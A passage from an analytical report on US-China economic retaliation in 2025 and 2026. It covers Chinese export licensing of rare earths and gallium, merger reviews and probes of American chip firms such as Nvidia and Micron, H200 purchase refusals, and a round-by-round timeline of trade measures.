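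China can ease the pressure without repealing its controls. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that by December 2025 MOFCOM had begun to issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, to selected exporters. The US government had announced a month earlier that such licences would effectively end the April controls, but the rule stayed in force, and anyone without a general licence still had to apply for each shipment. General licences also give China new leverage, because the companies that benefit from them could lose them.

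### Choosing the country and the firm

Yttrium is the clearest example of MOFCOM treating countries differently. China's yttrium exports to the United States fell 95%, from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls to 17 tons in the eight months after, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Aerospace companies, which use yttrium to keep engine parts from melting, said they were rationing it. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* finds that shipments of yttrium oxide began to recover only in March 2026, months after the two governments agreed to a truce.

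Annual figures make this look much milder. In the same study, American purchases of yttrium oxide fell by only about 75% in 2025, because the year includes three months of normal trade. The US Geological Survey's *Yttrium* (2026) lists the United States as the third-largest buyer of Chinese yttrium that year, after Japan and South Korea.

Magnets show a smaller difference. CSIS reports that in November 2025 Chinese magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while American imports were 11% lower. European firms may have been restocking after the shortage, so the 60% probably overstates how well supplied they were. But the American decline lasted. Sanderson finds that shipments to the United States had returned to their 2024 average by July 2025 but were 22% lower over the twelve months to April 2026 than over the previous twelve, according to the Center on Global Energy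 Policy.

In China Services Info's *Ministry rare earth export applications approved*, the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi gives the official view that the controls do not target any particular economy and that China promptly approves licences for civilian use. American buyers of yttrium include many makers of jet engines and military equipment, which would explain some refusals. This does not explain a 95% fall well, since ceramics and lighting account for most civilian demand.

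MOFCOM also learns from the applications who needs which materials. Applicants must disclose every intermediate and final destination and supply technical descriptions, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Expands Export Controls on Rare Earths, Magnets, and High-Tech Materials*. German carmakers had to promise in a letter with each batch that no military user would get the magnets. Sanderson argues that Beijing now has a better view of Western supply chains than many Western companies do, since they often do not know what their suppliers' suppliers buy. A licensing office can thus produce Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect even in a commodity trade, if one seller dominates.

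The information in license applications makes later retaliation more precise. Officials who have read a year of applications can see which American companies have no second supplier and which Chinese exporters would suffer from losing them as customers.

### What happened to trade in 2025

Chinese magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025. Manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Asia ran short, some cut output, and several temporarily stopped production lines. The European car parts association CLEPA spoke of "significant disruption". A rare earth executive told Sanderson that a ship carrying magnets to General Motors had to turn back, though Sanderson has no other source for the story.

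China then granted the licences, and it exported more magnets in 2025 as a whole than in 2024. Its total exports of rare earth products reached a record 62,585 tonnes. Exports of raw materials did worse. Dysprosium oxide exports fell to zero in May, terbium oxide exports also collapsed, and exports of the seven controlled elements declined over the year.

In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. China imposed the ban a month later. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, judge it a failure because American gallium consumption rose slightly, from 18,700 kilograms in 2024 to 19,000 in 2025. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, although China forbade nearly all gallium sales to the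 United States that year.

Much of that metal was probably Chinese. The only other countries still producing primary gallium in 2025 were Japan and Russia, which together made about 9,000 kilograms, according to Schnebele. Even if American firms had bought all of it, at least 16,000 kilograms must have come from scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal resold from third countries. Kumar and Kotasthane mention smuggling and rerouting but give no figures for either. Gallium is easy to reroute because one lorry could carry the 19,000 kilograms that the United States uses in a year.

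Kumar and Kotasthane also say the 2023 licences reduced American imports of gallium arsenide wafers, which fell by 62% by weight that year. This is doubtful because China had supplied less than 5% of those wafers and the licences applied only from August.

China's restrictions on germanium were harder to evade because it cut exports to everyone, leaving less metal for middlemen to resell. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18,787 in the same months of 2024, and only 7,520 in the same months of 2025, according to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026). Buyers may have stocked up in 2023 before licensing began, but that cannot explain the further fall in 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two thirds that year. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, which Tolcin attributes mostly to buyers anticipating tariffs on Canada, but combined imports of the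 metal and dioxide still fell by a quarter.

The US government has published no consumption figures after 2021, so the evidence is too thin to support Kumar and Kotasthane's conclusion that American germanium consumption did not seem to fall either. Recycling and stockpiles probably filled some of the supply gap.

The ban seems to have encouraged hoarding of antimony. American imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 tonnes in 2024 to 39,000 in 2025. Official "apparent consumption" rose by more than half, but this measure counts imports whether a factory uses them or stores them. The price rose from $9.80 a pound in August 2024 to $27.50 in June 2025, then fell to $20.30 by November, according to Klochko.

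High prices did much less harm than missing shipments. The average price of American gallium imports rose from $365 a kilogram in 2023 to $580 in 2025, which added only about $5 million to the country's gallium bill that year. Tripling the price of rare earths would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, according to the IEA, and a carmaker would pay that to keep a production line running. The shortage hurts only if no one will sell at any price for a few weeks, so delaying licences can be more effective than charging more for them.

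Prices are better evidence of how far the controls divide the market. By spring 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. If the only cause had been a global shortage, Chinese buyers would have paid similar prices.

### Japan after 2010

China used rare earths to retaliate before it could do so through licensing. In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol vessels in disputed waters, and Japan detained its captain. Rare earth shipments from China to Japan then stopped for a while, though Beijing never acknowledged an embargo.

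Sanderson calls the embargo's effect immediate and cites the price of dysprosium oxide, which rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. But the rise began long before the collision and continued for almost a year after it, so these figures don't show an immediate effect. China was also limiting rare earth exports worldwide through quotas. The embargo may have caused panic buying, but the quotas probably caused much of the increase.

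The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export quotas and duties at the World Trade Organization in 2012, and China lost in 2014. The licences of 2025 avoid the weaknesses of both older methods. They set no limit on quantity, officials can vary them by customer, and Beijing can defend them as a way to keep military materials from foreign armies. World trade rules give governments much more room to restrict trade for security than to ration exports.

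Japan's response is the best evidence of how long diversification takes. In 2011 its state minerals agency, JOGMEC, helped invest $250 million in the Australian company Lynas, which mines in Australia and refines in Malaysia. That made Lynas a large producer of light rare earths. JOGMEC financed its expansion into heavy rare earths only in 2023, and in May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide. JOGMEC has also backed a French refinery, and Japanese firms have built magnet plants in Vietnam.

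Even so, China supplied about 76% of Japan's rare earth imports in January 2026. That month, China banned exports of dual-use items that could strengthen Japan's military, after Prime Minister Takaichi said Japan would help defend Taiwan. Sanderson considers Japan the most successful country at diversifying, but after fifteen years of effort it still depended on China enough for Beijing to use that dependence again.

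### How quickly the leverage fades

Buyers can adapt more quickly to the loss of some minerals than others. Kumar and Kotasthane distinguish goods whose main seller dominates on price from goods that nobody else knows how to make. They put gallium and germanium in the first group and advanced lithography machines in the second. A long period of high prices will bring in competitors for the first group. Rare earths fall somewhere in between. Several countries can mine them, a few can separate them, and hardly any outside China and Japan can make good magnets in large quantities.

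Stockpiles are the quickest defence. The IEA estimates that countries outside the dominant supplier could hold emergency stocks of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. At 2025 import prices, a year's supply of gallium for the United States would cost about $11 million. But a buyer needs to build the stockpile before exports require a licence. After that, the exporting state can refuse any order that looks larger than the customer's factory needs, and it is unlikely to approve one for a foreign defence reserve.

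Antimony mines came next. A company in Montana began mining in 2025, and another in Idaho broke ground that October with a conditional $80 million award from the Pentagon. Gallium is taking longer, although it needs no new mines. Companies have announced projects in five countries, but in late 2025 the US government was still paying for research and a demonstration plant. China could also flood the gallium market whenever it wanted to discourage a rival, because its plants can make about 1.6 million kilograms a year and made only 900,000 in 2025.

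Price floors are meant to deal with that threat. The Pentagon has promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The oxides averaged about $69 in 2025, and at that price the guarantee would cost the government about $41 a kilogram. China controls the price through its production quotas, so it can make the guarantee more expensive by letting its companies produce more. The benchmark for the guarantee also comes from a price agency in Beijing. The IEA finds that cash grants improve a typical refinery's returns more cheaply than price support does, but a grant doesn't protect the refinery if prices later collapse.

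CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in US federal commitments to rare earth projects, so money is not the main constraint in the United States. Companies there have announced or begun building plants that could make up to 50,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2030. The country now imports about 3,000 tonnes a year. Most of those plants will probably never run at full capacity, if companies build them at all. The IEA expects existing and planned refineries outside China to handle only about two thirds of the rare earths mined outside China in 2035, and planned magnet factories to handle only a third, so some of the new ore would still have to go to China.

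From 1 January 2027, US military suppliers may not use rare earth magnets from China, and CSIS doubts that all of them can comply.

Substitutes help more in civilian products than in weapons. Silicon chips compete with gallium arsenide in phones and solar panels, but Schnebele finds no effective replacement for it in many military uses. Magnet makers, including Chinese ones, are learning to use less dysprosium and terbium. This will reduce China's leverage over car companies first, since missiles and jet engines have to withstand more heat.

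On this evidence, China's power to cause a sudden shortage should fade within a few years for antimony, and perhaps for gallium if governments build stockpiles. For heavy rare earths and magnets, it could last into the 2030s. The controls themselves also prompted much of the diversification since 2023, so China's retaliation has reduced its future leverage.

### Retaliation or industrial policy?

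Sanderson makes the best case that China might have restricted these minerals even without American chip controls. Beijing has treated rare earths as strategic since the 1990s and has long wanted to export magnets and motors instead of raw materials, so that more of the value is added at home. Its tax system already encourages this. A Chinese magnet maker can reclaim the 13% value-added tax when it exports magnets, while a foreign magnet maker that buys Chinese oxide gets no refund.

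The controls gave Chinese manufacturers a further advantage. They could buy dysprosium for a fifth of the European price and make magnets for export, and the exemption for electronic products rewarded foreign companies that bought finished parts from China. The April 2025 rule also came a month after shipments from Myanmar collapsed, when Chinese refiners had good reason to keep heavy rare earths at home. China has kept the April licences throughout the truce, although it suspended the stricter rules of October 2025, including Announcement No. 61.

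The need to conserve scarce ore explains the choice of metals better than the choice of countries targeted. It gives no reason to ban gallium sales to one country, or to withhold yttrium from American engine makers while selling it to Japan and South Korea. The timing also suggests retaliation, since new controls arrived within days of American chip rules or tariffs. The licences also stayed in place even though Myanmar's exports recovered in April 2025.

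China's controls were probably meant both to retaliate and to serve its own industrial aims. Officials seem to have had a list of controls they already wanted, and to have used American measures as occasions to introduce them. Medeiros and Polk see a shift in this direction from late 2024. In January 2025, for example, China moved to restrict technology for a type of battery in which its firms lead the world, which protected that lead as much as it punished other countries.

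For a foreign government, the difference matters most in negotiations. Beijing can give up the retaliatory part with little harm to its own industry by speeding up approvals, granting general licences or allowing yttrium exports again. It has much less reason to abolish the licensing system, which lets it see who its customers are and helps its factories whether or not it has a dispute with Washington. Sanderson expects the April controls to outlast any trade deal.

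## Retaliation by refusing goods and investigating companies

China has leverage as a buyer as well as a seller. Qualcomm, an American maker of phone chips, earned about two thirds of its 2017 revenue there. A government that controls access to such a market can turn away a supplier's goods, hold up its mergers or put it under investigation. Medeiros and Polk think Beijing wants to do targeted damage to a few prominent American firms to limit how far officials in Washington are willing to go.

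### Mergers and investigations

China can hold up a deal between two foreign companies because its merger law, like that of the United States and the EU, applies to any firm with enough sales in the country. The regulator can stop a deal without refusing it, because merger contracts set a deadline and the buyer usually gives up and pays the other company a fee if China hasn't decided by then. Without a decision, there is also nothing to appeal.

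| Case | American measures shortly before | Legal ground | Outcome | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, 2018 | Export ban on ZTE, first trade war tariffs | Merger review | No decision by the deadline, so Qualcomm dropped the $44 billion deal | $2 billion fee to NXP |
| Micron, 2023 | Chip controls of October 2022 | Cybersecurity review | Ban on purchases by operators of critical infrastructure | Over a tenth of worldwide revenue at risk, by Micron's estimate |
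| Intel's purchase of Tower, 2023 | Chip controls, planned limits on investment in Chinese chips | Merger review | No decision by the deadline, so Intel dropped the $5.4 billion deal | $353 million fee to Tower |
| Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, from December 2024 | Wider controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | Breach of merger conditions | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 | Possible fine |

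By July 2018, Qualcomm had approval to buy NXP from eight of the nine authorities it needed, all except China's. Chinese officials denied that this was related to the trade war, and they had a plausible competition concern, since Qualcomm already held patents that phone makers could hardly avoid and NXP was strong in chips for mobile payments. But that December, after Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires, the White House said Xi was open to approving the deal if Qualcomm proposed it again. Qualcomm replied that the deal was over. The market could have changed little in four months, so if the White House reported Xi correctly, competition was probably not the main obstacle.

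The Intel case is weaker evidence of retaliation. Intel's deal to buy Tower, an Israeli company that makes older types of chips for other firms, collapsed a week after President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology. But the contract had set that date months earlier, so we can infer little from the timing about what Chinese officials were thinking.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced its review of Micron on 31 March 2023, the same day Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment. In May it said that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems, but published no details. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese customers could buy memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese firms instead, whereas nobody could have replaced Nvidia at the time. Micron had also accused Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker,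 of stealing its designs, before BIS put that firm on the Entity List in 2018.

Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli firm whose networking technology lets thousands of processors work together, for about $7 billion. China's merger authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), approved the purchase in April 2020 with seven conditions, two of them confidential. According to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), the public conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers. American controls later barred it from selling its best chips in China, so Nvidia may have been unable to satisfy both governments.

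SAMR opened its case against Nvidia a week after BIS widened the chip controls in December 2024. On 15 September 2025 it announced in a one-sentence statement that Nvidia had broken the law (Chan 2025, *China says Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, according to a preliminary investigation*). American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid that week, and Fortune (2025) reports that analysts saw the finding as a way to gain leverage in the talks. *China accuses NVIDIA of violating anti-monopoly laws* (Duong 2025) cites a report that SAMR had reached its conclusions several weeks earlier and held them back. If so, SAMR chose the date to suit the talks.

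Fortune puts the possible fine at 1% to 5% of Nvidia's sales in China in the previous year, while Caixin Global (2025) says a 2022 amendment allows up to 10% of revenue. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in the financial year before the finding, so the fine would be between $170 million and $1.7 billion. American rules cost Nvidia more. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), restrictions on a single chip, the H20, left it with about $2.5 billion of undeliverable goods in one quarter of 2025 and potential losses of $8 billion in the next.

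China opened two more cases that autumn. One was an anti-dumping investigation into chips from Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and other American firms. Such investigations can lead to tariffs on goods sold too cheaply. The other concerned Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip designer. In November 2025 the White House said that China would move to end its investigations of American chip companies. If China kept that promise, the Nvidia case would be included.

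### Why China left permitted chips unbought

In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the American thresholds. It allowed them again in July. On 31 July China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the chip's security risks, including suspected tracking features. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the more powerful H200. After BIS eased its policy in January 2026, Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), the technology publication The Information reported in July that Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000, about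 a quarter of the American ceiling. Chinese officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training models and to prefer Chinese chips for inference, which means running a finished model.

Retaliation explains China's refusals poorly, because it should follow a new restriction, and both times China turned chips away after Washington had loosened its rules. Resentment of the terms may still have played a part. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before going to China. Fudan University argues that accepting such terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

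That detour, which includes testing, also made Chinese officials more worried about tampering, according to Fudan University. But a government convinced that Nvidia's chips contained hidden access would be unlikely to let its largest internet companies train models on them. Officials had more reason to worry that the United States would cut off supply, because it had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months.

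Support for Chinese chipmakers is the explanation that best fits the details. Beijing let in some chips for training, where Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200, and reserved other work, which Chinese chips can already do, for domestic firms. Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. More customers would bring them revenue and give programmers a reason to write software for their chips. AI companies have little reason to consider these benefits when choosing a supplier, so they tend to buy more from Nvidia than the government would like. Limiting those purchases is the kind of early defence that Clayton and colleagues' theory of coercion predicts.

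Beijing may also have held back purchases so that it could later offer them as a concession. Trump said after the Beijing summit in May 2026 that "something could happen" on the H200, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not a major topic there. No exchange followed to show what China wanted in return. The Mellanox finding looks much more like a bargaining move, because SAMR announced it during negotiations and could settle it with little harm to Chinese industry.

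### Where purchases stood in late 2026

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered by indirect routes.

The Hong Kong figure may be too high. Even at $20,000 a chip, the stock would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia might have sold the rest earlier, or might still own it. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments and planned no more. It gave no reason, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes, so either US or Chinese policy could be responsible.

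Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three firms ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, workstation cards weak enough to export under American rules. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million, twice what Nvidia could reportedly make worldwide in 2027. One source expected Nvidia to deliver 5% to 10% of the cards ordered. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the total exaggerates demand. Even so, the orders are hard to reconcile with Trump's explanation that the Chinese "chose not to" buy the H200, since the government made that choice and many companies would have bought the chip.

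### Refusing goods compared with withholding them

A refusal to buy can harm one company without affecting others. When China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) delays export licences for magnets, factories in Germany and Japan run short along with American ones. When China's market regulator (SAMR) lets a merger between an American company and one in a third country lapse, the loss falls on those two companies, and the one in the third country receives a termination fee as partial compensation.

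Refusing to buy a country's goods usually does less harm than refusing to supply it. A carmaker without magnets can't finish its cars, while a chipmaker without Chinese customers loses sales but may find other buyers. In 2026 demand for AI chips exceeded supply, so Nvidia could probably have sold much of its output elsewhere. China's own AI companies had fewer alternatives. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier.

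Limits on purchases are also easier to deny than mineral controls, which rely on published lists. Officials can simply tell companies what to buy, and the public learns of it from anonymous sources, if at all. A cybersecurity review is more open because the regulator announces the result, but the regulator can still keep the evidence secret.

China can reverse some of these measures faster than others. It could release the chips in Hong Kong within days and can end investigations almost as quickly, but a failed merger usually can't be revived, as Xi's reported offer to Qualcomm showed. China can also use purchases as a reward. In November 2026 a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, the largest order from a Chinese airline since 2017, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

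Withholding minerals erodes China's leverage over time, whereas refusing American chips erodes American leverage by pushing Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers. Beijing therefore has a reason to keep refusing chips even if Washington offers nothing in return. But doing so also reduces China's leverage over the company that sells them. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from over 20% to around 5%, so Nvidia now has much less to lose if China cuts off the rest.

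### Companies as lobbyists against controls

Some Chinese strategists hoped that foreign companies afraid of losing sales in China would press their own governments to ease restrictions. China can also punish companies that lobby for restrictions. In 2025, it put the gene-sequencing company Illumina on its Unreliable Entity List. According to Medeiros and Polk, Illumina had reportedly lobbied hard for a bill to shut Chinese competitors out of parts of the American market. Other firms could conclude that it is safer not to lobby for such measures.

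Nvidia is the strongest evidence that such pressure works. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump days before the administration allowed H20 sales again, and lobbied for months before BIS eased its H200 policy. But both decisions also followed trade negotiations in which China could threaten to withhold rare earths, and Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal on magnets. The lobbying may have helped, but the timing doesn't show how much it mattered compared with China's leverage over rare earths.

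It is also doubtful that Chinese pressure made Nvidia lobby against American controls. The controls had cost it far more than SAMR was likely to, so it already had good reason to oppose them. Nvidia blamed "outdated" American curbs when the RTX Pro 5500 orders became public (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Micron was a clearer victim of retaliation, but BIS still tightened its chip controls five months after China banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure.

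The events of November 2026 show that even a well-connected executive may be able to change little. Huang resigned on 12 November over extramarital affairs, including one with a businesswoman accused of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Trump pressed for his return, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes former CIA official Dennis Wilder calling this "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports. But the administration had just restricted chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that on the day Huang returned, the administration also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought Nvidia's chips, and a Singapore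 subsidiary of Alibaba.

Congress was even more hostile. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and promised to comply with whatever policy the government sets. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit before national security, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Smuggling and the spying allegation explain much of this anger, so the hearing is a poor guide to how Congress treats corporate lobbying in general.

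Concessions to Beijing can also make a company less persuasive in Washington. The day before the hearing, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that to win approval for the Mellanox purchase, Nvidia had agreed not to move certain critical technology to the United States. He did not say which technology or whether the commitment still applied. Nvidia declined to comment.

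## The order of moves between Washington and Beijing, 2025–2026

The table shows four rounds of moves since the spring of 2025. It lists China's mineral licences, blacklists and company investigations in date order, alongside the American measures that came before and after them. Each delay is the time between one announcement and the next.

| Round | Measure | Answer | Delay | Instrument | Outcome |
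|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | US tariff of 34%, 2 April | Chinese tariff of 34%, rare earth licences and 27 company listings, 4 April | 2 days | Matching and different | Tariffs rose to 125%, then a truce in Geneva on 12 May |
| | Slow rare earth licences after the Geneva truce | US limits on chip design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts, late May | About 2 weeks | Different | London talks in June; US lifted its limits in early July |
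| Autumn 2025 | US 50% rule, 29 September | Chinese controls on rare earths and other goods, 9 October | 10 days | Matching and different | See next row |
| | Chinese controls, 9 October | US threat of 100% tariffs and software controls, 10 October | 1 day | Different | One-year truce after the Busan meeting of 30 October |
| June 2026 | Additions to the Pentagon blacklist, early June | 10 firms on the Chinese control list, 46 barred from government procurement, 22 June | About 2 weeks | Mostly matching | Both sides kept their measures |
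| November 2026 | US rule on remote access to chips, 16 November | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November | 1 day | Words only | No countermeasure by 5 December |

### Spring 2025: tariffs, rare earths and chip software

Trump threatened a 10% duty on Chinese goods on 21 January 2025, the day after taking office, and ordered it on 1 February. China responded on 4 February with measures against Google, farm equipment makers and other American businesses, according to The Star's *Trump's trade war with China in 2025* (2025). Dunham's *A complete chronology of the 2025 U.S.-China trade tensions (updated)* (2025) also lists 15% tariffs on American coal and liquefied natural gas among China's measures.

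The April exchange was much larger. China matched the new American tariff of 34%, and over the following week both governments raised their rates to 84% and then 125%. China then said it would ignore any further increases, because American goods could no longer sell in China at those rates. Matching tariffs was a poor strategy for Beijing because the United States buys about three times as many goods from China as it sells there. The export licence requirements for rare earths that China announced with its 34% tariff did more harm to American industry than the tariffs that followed.

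In Geneva the two sides cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. It suspended the company listings but kept requiring licences for rare earth exports, and magnets remained scarce. Washington considered this a breach. Beijing objected that on 13 May, the day after the truce, BIS had warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law.

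It is therefore hard to say who started the second half of this round. American officials could present their late-May restrictions as a response to slow licences, which Chinese officials could in turn present as a response to the Huawei warning. The licensing office may also have been overwhelmed, in which case the United States was retaliating for a delay that China had not intended.

The American restrictions covered chip design software, ethane and aircraft engines, all of which China would have had trouble replacing. American firms dominate chip design software. The United States supplies nearly all of China's imported ethane, a raw material for plastics. China's new airliner, the C919, uses engines from a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran. BIS could act quickly because it imposed several of these limits through letters to individual suppliers, which take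 far less work than writing a regulation.

Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London a few days later. In what was in effect an exchange, China agreed to speed up rare earth licences, and in early July the United States allowed exports of the software, ethane and engine parts to resume. In August the two governments extended the Geneva truce to 10 November 2025. Dreyer, writing for the American Chamber of Commerce in China, says the meetings in Geneva, London, Stockholm and Madrid showed both how divided the two governments were and how much they needed to stabilise relations.

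### Autumn 2025: the 50% rule and the Busan truce

BIS announced its 50% rule two weeks after the Madrid meeting. The Deep Dive's *Beijing Answers US Rule With Rare Earth Export Controls* cites an estimate that the rule raised the number of restricted Chinese firms from about 1,400 to 20,000. China responded on 9 October with measures that included Announcement No. 61, its licensing rule for goods made abroad. It also added more rare earths and dozens of items of processing equipment to its ordinary export controls. Business Standard lists industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology among the other targets.

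The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November and export controls on "critical software". Neither took effect. Negotiators met in Malaysia in late October, and Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, three weeks after the Chinese announcement.

Under the truce, the United States suspended the 50% rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China suspended the October controls and its 2024 ban on selling gallium and some other materials to American buyers. It promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. Reuters' *Timeline of US Trade War with China* (2025) records that China also paused port fees on ships linked to the United States.

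The bargain looks good for China compared with the position on 28 September, the day before the 50% rule. Part of what Beijing gave up was a set of controls that it had announced three weeks earlier and never fully applied, and it kept the April licences that had done the real damage. But Beijing also suspended a gallium ban that was almost a year old, and its soybean purchases were a genuine concession. The 50% rule that the United States suspended was also new, having been in force for only six weeks.

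The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down, and that seems right. The controls got an American measure suspended, but China's earlier use of rare earths, in April, had not deterred BIS from writing it.

### Summer 2026: one blacklist for another

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders reaffirmed the truce. Within weeks both governments were restricting each other's companies again.

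The Pentagon added Chinese companies to its blacklist in early June. China Daily's *China urges US to treat Chinese companies fairly, halt blacklist* (2026) reported a protest on 13 June, and China followed with its own listings and a procurement ban nine days later. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, as saying that every target was connected to the military. The spokesperson also asked Washington to help maintain "a constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability", which suggests that Beijing was not trying to end the truce.

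Analysts disagreed about how serious China's order was. Those who called it calibrated were more accurate, because it listed ten companies and did not stop Chinese minerals from reaching other American buyers. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, ranks it among the most significant escalations since Busan, and quotes Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute on China's "new critical mineral export restrictions". That description is misleading, even though two of the listed companies produce rare earths.

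In May, Washington moved to close a loophole that let the overseas units of Chinese companies get advanced chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). On 4 June, MOFCOM protested that American export controls were disrupting the chip supply chain, but it appears to have taken no further action. This response was milder than the sanctions Beijing imposed in the same weeks over an addition to a Pentagon procurement list, even though the chip restriction could reduce the computing power available to Chinese AI companies.

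On 5 August China answered two more American agencies. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a package of countermeasures against the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale:

- stricter, case-by-case review of drone parts and technology going to the United States;
- sanctions on Compliance Testing, an American testing company that had helped the FCC, alongside the six listings over Xinjiang;
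- a halt to follow-up factory inspections by American certification bodies;
- a national security investigation, the first of its kind in China, into imported printers and copiers that run on foreign software.

China's measures against an American testing company and certification bodies look like retaliation in kind, since the FCC had begun withdrawing recognition from Chinese test laboratories in 2025. MOFCOM called the whole package "generally restrained" and threatened more if the US imposed new restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

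American and Chinese officials kept negotiating despite these moves, and held their eighth round of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. On the last day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would be extended from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. According to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Xi then visited Washington. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists the results, including a coal deal, more flights, plans for communication about AI, and an agreement to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods.

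The first truce after Busan lasted a year, and the extension lasts two months. Short renewals give both sides less certainty, but they also make cheating riskier, because the other government can soon punish it by letting the truce expire.

### November 2026: a threat China has not carried out

China carried out its part of the extension on 9 November, a day before the truce would have lapsed, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). A week later BIS published its rule restricting chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

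MOFCOM responded in a statement on the evening of 17 November, accusing Washington of going against what the two presidents had agreed, asking for talks, and promising countermeasures if the United States insisted on having its own way. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports a similar warning from the Foreign Ministry the same day.

The rule took effect on 19 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement over chips. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. On 23 November BIS filed another order, which added the cloud company Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia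 and Thailand to the Entity List because of a risk that they would divert chips. The order did not accuse them of having done so (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

Washington had insisted, in any ordinary sense of the word. The next day, China moved the end of its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials from 27 November 2026 to 27 January 2027.

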